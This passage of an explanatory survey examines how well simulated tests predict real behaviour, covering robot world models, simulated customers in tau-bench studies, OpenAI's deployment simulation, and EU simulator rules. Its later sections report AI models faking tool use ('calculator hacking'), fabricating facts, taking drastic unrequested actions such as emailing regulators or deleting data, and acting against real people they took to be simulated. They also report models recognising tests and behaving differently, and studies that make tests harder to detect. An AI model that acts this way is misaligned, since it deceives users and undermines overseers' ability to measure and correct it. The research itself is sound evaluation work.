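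*H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, which makes rank correlations unstable, so it pools 16 combinations of method and task. The pooled correlation is more stable, but it also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. A simulator that captures only which tasks are easy could therefore get a high pooled correlation without ranking the methods correctly on any task.

Wang and colleagues suggest using simulated scores to pick promising policies before any real trials. The evidence best supports this use when one policy is far ahead of another.

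Rare failures hardly affect the correlation. Suppose one of the eight policies, whose real success rates range from 10% to 80%, knocks over a bystander's coffee in 0.5% of runs. If the simulator counts these runs as successes and is otherwise perfect, the correlation stays above 0.999. It would be just as high if the robot hit the bystander instead, because the correlation doesn't reflect how serious a failure is.

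World models can also misrepresent why a policy fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and in a conventional simulator for two-armed robots. They sorted the failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The world models' rates for each kind of error were wrong by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. None of the seven reliably showed how policies differed in the stage of a task at which they failed, not even the one that best tracked overall success rates.

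The researchers then looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving or resizing an object, that caused a policy's success rate to drop in the conventional simulator. In 95.2% of these comparisons, the world models understated the drop. In one example, a robot has to put a cloth in a basket. Moving the basket makes the robot's success rate collapse in the conventional simulator, but the world model still shows it succeeding.

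## Language-model agents tested with simulated and with human users

In tests of customer-service agents, the customer is the hardest part to simulate. A program can store an airline's bookings exactly, along with the correct outcome of a request to change one. But another language model usually plays the traveller who makes the request, and a real traveller might lead the same agent to a different outcome.

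### A fixed answer and a simulated customer

τ-bench, one of the benchmarks in which Zhu and colleagues found faulty tasks, works this way. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has an instruction that only the customer sees, and in the original version GPT-4 plays the customer. The agent has the company's policy and software tools for reading and changing its records, but it has to find out what the customer wants by asking.

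In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the water bottle, refunded to a particular credit card, and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

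The stored answer is correct only if the instruction allows a single outcome. If the instruction did not specify a payment method, the customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, leaving different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones that agents rarely passed. They acknowledge that a pass may not show good service, because an agent could break the policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

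The customer also has to follow the instruction. A competent agent can fail if the customer accepts the wrong chair or forgets to ask for the second amount. Simulated customers make such mistakes too. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated customer broke the rules of its role in nearly a quarter of successful runs on tasks like those in τ-bench.

### 451 people in the customer's place

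Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the automatic scoring stayed the same. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

The researchers built the User-Sim Index to compare the models with the people. It is the average of six scores out of 100, four of which cover behaviour. For each kind of behaviour, the score is 200 times the smaller of the simulated and human rates, divided by the sum of the two rates. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7.

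The fifth score covers the agent's success rates. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the difference between the simulated and human success rates at each level, and average the absolute differences to get the *calibration error*. The score is 100 minus this error in percentage points. The sixth score covers how the customers rated the agent in a survey.

The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the highest index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a much lower one. The first column compares the groups of people with one another.

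| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| How customers give information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

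Communication style accounts for about 42% of the gap between the index scores of 76.0 and 92.7, and success rates account for about 4%. As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved very unlike a person, but the success rates it produced matched those from people as closely as one group of people matched another. The fifth score, which compares success rates, is therefore more useful than the index for judging whether a pass rate will hold with real customers. Zhou and colleagues also advise reporting the index's component scores separately.

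#### How the simulated customers behaved

The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the human participants, and they differed less from one another. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. When an agent asked for identification, one participant typed only a name and postcode, while GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished that task in three messages, and the participant took eight.

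People were also more likely to complain. Simulated customers tended to suggest another approach when something went wrong. GPT-4o made such suggestions in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures come from matching words and phrases in all messages, so they do not measure how customers responded to a particular mistake.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers give agents an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often than with people when the customer was played by any of four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those four models were bad at following instructions, which would make the test harder without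 making it more realistic.

#### The automatic score and the customers' opinions

Participants judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic test had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes. They rated the agent's efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities nearly the same whether it had passed or failed.

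Some disagreement between the automatic score and the participants' opinions is expected. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden request passes the test, but the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Participants could also easily miss a refund to the wrong card, since they had no real money at stake. Neither measure is a complete test oracle, and a company would probably want both.

A language model's ratings could not replace the participants' ratings either. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey and rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a question with three possible answers.

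### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks only. They first changed the model that played the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched to a newer simulated customer between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

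To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each group, so the agent's simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50.0%. With participants in the United States, the success rate was 45.2%, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on those it had completed three times out of five.

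The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, by their own description.

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the success rate is almost exactly the simulated 50.0%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

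The gap in success rates between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study cannot show that dialect caused the gap.

Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. The agent's success rates with them ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration error was 18.9 points for Indian participants, the same as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English.

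### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that the agent generally looked better with simulated customers than with human ones, while Seshadri and colleagues found that it looked worse with simulated customers on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Much of the difference between these findings probably comes from the choice of tasks.

In the US results, the hardest of the six levels was the only one where simulation clearly underestimated the agent. The published averages imply that it overestimated the agent by an average of about 12 points across the other five. Seshadri and colleagues weighted all six levels equally, so the large underestimate on the hardest level offset much of the overestimate on the others, leaving a net overestimate of 4.8 points. If the hardest level had made up 5% of the tasks instead of a sixth, the same errors would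 have produced a net overestimate of about 10 points. The full set of shop tasks, with a simulated success rate of 67.8%, is easier than the 18 chosen ones, so it probably contains a smaller share of very hard tasks.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks may also be partly an artefact of how the researchers chose them. If an agent fails a task in all five simulated runs, its success rate with people can only be the same or higher. Some of these tasks were probably possible in simulation but failed every run by chance. A task with a 20% success rate has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row.

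Other differences between the studies are harder to allow for. Nearly half of the US participants in the earlier study spoke African American Vernacular English. If its sample had been more like that of Zhou and colleagues, the agent would probably have done better with people, and the simulation would have overestimated its performance by less. The studies also tested different agents, and only the later one included airline tasks. The two sets of results are compatible, but nobody has shown that the choice of tasks explains the whole difference.

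### What paid participants can show

The people in both studies were also playing a role. They were paid to act as customers seeking refunds, and they could misread the instructions or lose interest in ways that a person with a real broken air purifier would not. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. For simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%.

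Some of the drop in success rate with people may therefore come from their departures from the script rather than from weaknesses in the agent. A good agent should cope with real customers who get confused or change their minds. But if a customer changed their mind and got the new item, τ-bench would record a failure even though the agent had served them correctly.

The participants may also have been more orderly than real customers in some ways. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard poor-quality conversations. In a check, it rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher had judged acceptable. If it tended to reject conversations in which participants played the customer in unusual ways, the remaining ones would be too uniform.

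Both studies used τ-bench, and each tested only one agent with people, so they do not show whether simulated customers rank agents in the right order, which is what many developers use a benchmark for. As with robot policies, inflated success rates need not change the order, but they could if the inflation were largest for agents that are bad at getting information from people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

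### Attempts to build better simulated customers

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, and tested it on 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

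Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a name and city from each country. This lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. The test used only 18 tasks with five runs of each, so some of that change may be due to chance.

In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Osim-8B, on records of human behaviour. It scored 93.2 for its reactions to errors, nearly the same as people's 93.5, but its calibration error was 25.5 points, about twice that of DeepSeek-V3.1.

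Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report a calibration error of 6.9 points for their trained simulator, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people. This would be the best match so far, but the simulated and human conversations may have used different agents. The paper gives GPT-5.5 as the agent, yet its human figures, including the 63.6% success rate, are the same as those Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If the human conversations did use the older agent, the newer agent's greater ability could have offset a simulator that was too difficult, lowering the measured error. Phan and colleagues also measured an error of 13.5 points for Osim-8B, about half the figure its makers had reported, so results from different papers can't safely be compared.

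A simulated user can sound human and still give misleading test results. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which simulates people working with coding agents, four annotators compared pairs of real and simulated users and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time. That is close to chance, but it does not show that coding agents succeed equally often with both. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulators with 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study and found that the most human-sounding simulators were not necessarily the best at reproducing when and how the agent failed.

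The most direct way to check results from simulated users is to run a new trial with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports such a trial for assistants trained with simulators. Training with an unrealistic simulator can give an assistant the wrong habits. One assistant was trained with a language model told to play the user, and its scores with that simulated user rose. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. A second assistant was trained with a simulator that had been trained on human conversations, and people preferred it to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

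## Simulated deployments of language models compared with real ones

A company whose earlier model already has millions of users can test a new model on records of real conversations, instead of having a language model play a customer and invent the messages. Before release, it can cut those conversations off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. After release, it can check whether real replies go wrong as often as the simulated ones did.

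Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a method they call *deployment simulation* at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The dataset excludes business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

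### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers picked user messages at random, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write one reply. In early experiments, continuing the conversation for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Another model, GPT-5, graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful responses, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that the grader flags in it. After the release, the researchers used the same grader on the new model's real replies.

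A driving simulator generates the street, so the pedestrian's position is known. A simulated deployment of a language model uses real situations, with no record of whether a reply is acceptable, so a language model's judgement serves as the test oracle. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. Suppose that in every 100,000 replies, 5 are true misbehaviour and the grader also wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. The simulated and real deployments would both have a measured rate of 25, so the forecast would look perfect. If the next model never misbehaved, its measured rate would still be 20.

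For the dishonesty categories, the grader also reads the model's reasoning. For example, it flags a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true but its reasoning indicates otherwise. A model that reasons less openly could therefore get a better score without being more honest.

The main test used GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They also made retrospective forecasts for two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

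### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI usually tries to predict such changes with a set of *challenging prompts*, real messages that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the harmful-response categories. Across the three releases, real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

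Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Using prompts that no model fails is still a weakness, but 13 cases are too few to show how large simulation's advantage is.

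OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compares the forecast rates with the real ones for all 20 categories and all three releases. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 5 when the real rate is 10 is as large an error as forecasting 50 when it is 100. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

Much of that correlation comes from the large differences between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it gave extremist responses, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will correlate well with reality. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the real rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

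A formal test led to the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would forecast better than the previous rates, and they scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The comparison had at first looked more favourable to the simulation because someone had miscopied one of the previous rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

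Forecasting that the old rate will continue works well when the rate changes little. In the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
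| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the result. The last row covers *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low.

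Before a release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change, so it has to decide whether to believe a forecast that differs from the old rate. According to the published figures, eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of those were closer to the eventual rate than the old rate was, and four were further from it.

Comparing two simulations may be more reliable than comparing a simulation with a real rate. If the simulator halves every rate for both the old model and the new one, the simulated change still has the right direction. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. For this reason, OpenAI based its forecasts for GPT-5.6 on the difference between two simulations. It has not been able to check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly, because it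 has since changed the simulation too much.

#### Behaviour that is new or rare

The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. However, this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers ran the search retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the search detects anything that appears at least ten times.

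Simulated deployments mostly miss failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, the limit OpenAI gives. If a disastrous reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing even one. OpenAI therefore still uses prompts designed to provoke such failures.

### Separating the environment from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use. These two errors correspond to a driving simulator's wrong responses and wrong situations, and Williams and colleagues could measure each once GPT-5.4 was in use. The old conversations also contain the old model's replies, which the new model might not have written.

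Another simulation of GPT-5.4 started from conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 itself. Only the environment differs from the real deployment, so any difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the environment or from chance. The difference between this simulation's rate and the original simulation's must come from the conversations, since nothing else changed.

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000. The simulation gives 10 when it starts from the new conversations and 15 when it starts from the old ones. The simulated environment lowers the rate by a factor of 4, and the old conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of about 2.7.

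For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

The researchers mainly suspect that they generated replies with different software from the real service, a difference they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem because calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, and a simulated browser that offers or returns something slightly different could easily change how often the hacking happens. The study does not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the other software.

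Outdated conversations mattered less, though they may matter more if a new model attracts new uses. Rates also drifted while a single model was in service, and for a typical category this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions then, so users may not have caused all of the drift. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations rather than those from a longer period.

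WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which researchers outside OpenAI can use. With 100,000 of these older conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, tests with WildChat correctly predicted which would misbehave less. This is better than chance but far from dependable.

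### Tools that change the world

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Each result depends on the state of a computer that has changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

One solution is to test only up to the point where the agent calls a tool. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that screens customer-service agents this way. Tools that only look something up may stay live, while those that change anything return made-up responses in the right format. This caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers, but it could not test what happens after a correct call, such as whether a booking is changed or how long the system takes.

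For its own employees' coding tasks, OpenAI had another language model play the tools. Williams and colleagues gave this model four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it could repeat a recorded result when the agent made the same call
- a copy of the program files from that time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- permission to read from network services, but not to change them.

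The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra help, it mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

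The 49.5% figure depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the result, and a different model might detect things that it missed. In OpenAI's later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the judge picked the simulated transcript 42% of the time. The recorded conversation also helps less when a new model takes different steps in the task, as in the tests built from recorded tool calls.

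The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees began to use the model, although the absolute number of such actions stayed low.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model might behave more carefully because it recognizes that somebody is testing it rather than using it in earnest. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and the change in behavior can make a test's measured rate misleading even when the task is realistic and the grader is correct. A driving network may do worse on simulated images, but it does not drive more carefully because it has worked out that the street is simulated.

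Researchers mainly measure this awareness by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, or by showing a model the finished transcript and asking whether it came from a test. Counting remarks probably underestimates awareness, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3%, down from 11.0%. Counting only the remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

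Conventional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as an exam-style question. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Some of the mistakes on real conversations are understandable, because people ask ChatGPT for help with homework or try to find out what it can do.

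Replaying real conversations avoids most of the problem, but only for situations common enough to appear in the records. To test whether a model would sabotage safety research, testers have to invent a situation in which it could.

#### Cues in the task and cues in the setting

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguished two things that could reveal that a test is invented, a suspicious task and a fake-looking setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the tools for another. They made the setting more convincing by adding instructions and tools copied from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

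They then compared three sets of transcripts.

| Transcripts | Task | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute's own use of Claude Code | Real | Real |
| The same tasks, summarised and run again | Real | Simulated |
| Opportunities to sabotage safety research | Invented | Simulated |

If a model can tell the real sessions from the re-created ones, it must be recognizing the test from the setting, since the tasks are the same. If it can pick out only the sabotage scenarios, it is probably recognizing them from the task.

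The researchers showed models one transcript from each of two sets and asked which was the test. On the ordinary tasks, the best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did slightly worse than chance. All the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. Their explanations often cited an unusually sensitive situation or high stakes.

The real sessions all came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged test transcripts it had produced itself. Differences in style between the models could therefore have affected the results. The Institute's ordinary coding work may also be easier to imitate than a large company's.

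Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious. If an unusual and sensitive request would also make the model suspicious in real use, the model may behave the same way in both settings. This argument holds only if the test reproduces the mix of sensitive tasks that the model will get in real use, and nobody yet knows that mix.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged some cases, but people checked a sample of them and found that every flag in the sample was a mistake. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the models did not hold back because they suspected a test. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

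#### Making the setting more convincing

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways to make Petri's tests harder for models to recognise as tests. In the first, *critique refinement*, the model running the test drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the model under test criticises each version, and the model running the test rewrites it. After two rounds, the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The second, DISH, runs the model under test inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, and replaces only what it receives from outside.

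To measure realism, the researchers showed the model under test a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that cannot tell them apart should pick the simulated one half the time. The table shows how often the model picked the simulated transcript.

| Model under test | General tests, before | With critique refinement | Coding tests, before | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
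| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every figure rose, but the models could still identify most of the simulated transcripts. Combining the two techniques worked best on the coding tests, and even then GPT-5.5 mistook the simulated transcript for the real one only 9% of the time. The gains from critique refinement may be slightly overstated, because copies of the same model chose the most convincing messages and judged the finished transcripts.

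Most of these tests used dramatic tasks, which could have revealed that they were tests, so the researchers borrowed the Institute's design and re-created 50 real coding tasks. When the simulation used either technique alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 correctly identified the real session in more than 80% of pairs, compared with 62% for the best model in the earlier study. The two studies re-created the tasks differently, but newer models may also be better at recognizing a simulation.

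Making the test more realistic sometimes moved it away from its purpose. The score for keeping to the intended scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the others. GPT-5.5 mentioned the test's purpose in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so it more often steered the test towards something ordinary.

The models also behaved differently in the more realistic tests. Harmful requests in the original tests tended to be explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused them. It complied more often when the same kind of harm was a small part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in the realistic tests. Much of its misconduct in the original tests consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and it was rarely in a position to take such steps in the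 realistic ones. Unrealistic tests can therefore make some models look safer than they are and others more dangerous.

#### Which way the error goes

Language models often behave better when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused this difference and arose in a fifth of runs, it would lower the measured rate from 39% to 36%. Suspicion may not be the cause, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. The models rarely mentioned that the scene was simulated, even though the pictures did not look like photographs.

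Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse, because a model that suspects a test may produce whatever the researchers seem to be looking for, including misconduct. In their experiments, models that were told they were in real use still classified 15% to 55% of exchanges as tests. The evidence that models do this out of a wish to please is weaker, and the researchers say that their methods cannot clearly separate that motive from deliberate deception.

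Both kinds of error complicate an investigation of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's security tests, the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test, while describing them in its reasoning as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to see how common such misconduct was.

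In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether the online services they were using were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as made up in 89% of runs. A model that judges its surroundings to be fake may do things it would not do to real people, so the measured rate of misconduct could be too high.

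A model's belief that the exercise is testing its own conduct could have the opposite effect. This possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of Anthropic's later models, which also misbehaved less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of that improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

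Järviniemi and colleagues advise against ignoring misconduct when a model has correctly worked out that it is in a simulation, because models also draw this conclusion when it is false. They cite OpenAI's finding of signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal use. At that rate, 100,000 real tasks would include about 760 in which the model might treat real files and people as part of an exercise.

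## What standards and regulators require before simulated results count

When a manufacturer simulates a million runs of a driverless vehicle, the authority that approves the vehicle cannot repeat them all on real roads, so it has to decide whether to accept the simulated results as evidence. Engineers usually split that decision into verification, validation and accreditation.

*Verification* checks whether the simulator does what its designers specified. If the specification says that tyres lose 25% of their grip on a wet road, the program should reduce grip by 25%. *Validation* checks whether the simulator matches reality closely enough for its purpose. If real tyres lose 40%, the simulator passes verification but probably fails validation. *Accreditation* is the decision to accept the simulator for a stated use, made by whoever will rely on the results.

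The stated use matters because a simulator can be good enough for one test and not for another. Oefinger and colleagues describe accreditation as establishing that a simulator has enough fidelity for its declared use, not that it is as realistic as possible. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, write "sufficiently valid" instead of "valid" for the same reason. One of their examples is the choice between a simple model of a car's motion and a slower, more detailed one. The simple model may be adequate for some tests, and running the detailed one for those would waste computing time.

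In the earlier braking test, the simulated car stops after 26.25 m. Suppose the real car brakes 5% less hard and stops after about 27.2 m. If the pedestrian is 30 m ahead, both cars stop in time. If the pedestrian is 27 m ahead, the simulated car stops 0.75 m short and the real one hits the pedestrian at about 1.6 m/s. The same 5% braking error makes the simulator's verdict wrong only in the second test.

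### What the EU requires of a simulator

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles on fixed routes. Part of it covers the *virtual toolchain*, the simulation tools a manufacturer uses to support its safety claims. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but left the requirements for simulators unchanged.

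The manufacturer has to put its evidence in a "simulation handbook" and keep the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the simulator.

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to document |
|---|---|
| Versions | Which version of the toolchain produced each result, with a stored copy of every version behind the certification data |
| People | Why it trusts the skills of the teams that validate the simulator and run the tests |
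| Data | The data behind the models, their quality, and how engineers adjusted the models to fit them |
| Purpose and limits | The aim of the tests, the modelling assumptions, the known limitations and the fidelity needed |
| Verification | Checks for faults in the code, estimates of numerical error, and a wide search for inputs that cause unrealistic behaviour |
| Sensitivity | Which parameters affect the results most |
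| Validation | The scenarios and measurements for comparing the simulator with reality, and the results |
| Uncertainty | How errors in the data, parameters and assumptions affect the simulated results |

If a model includes random variation, the manufacturer must also be able to repeat a run exactly. This would be difficult with the CARLA setups in which every repeated scenario diverged.

The approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. Its assessment defines an "envelope" of uses for the simulator rather than giving it a general certificate. The envelope might include dry city streets below 50 km/h and exclude snow.

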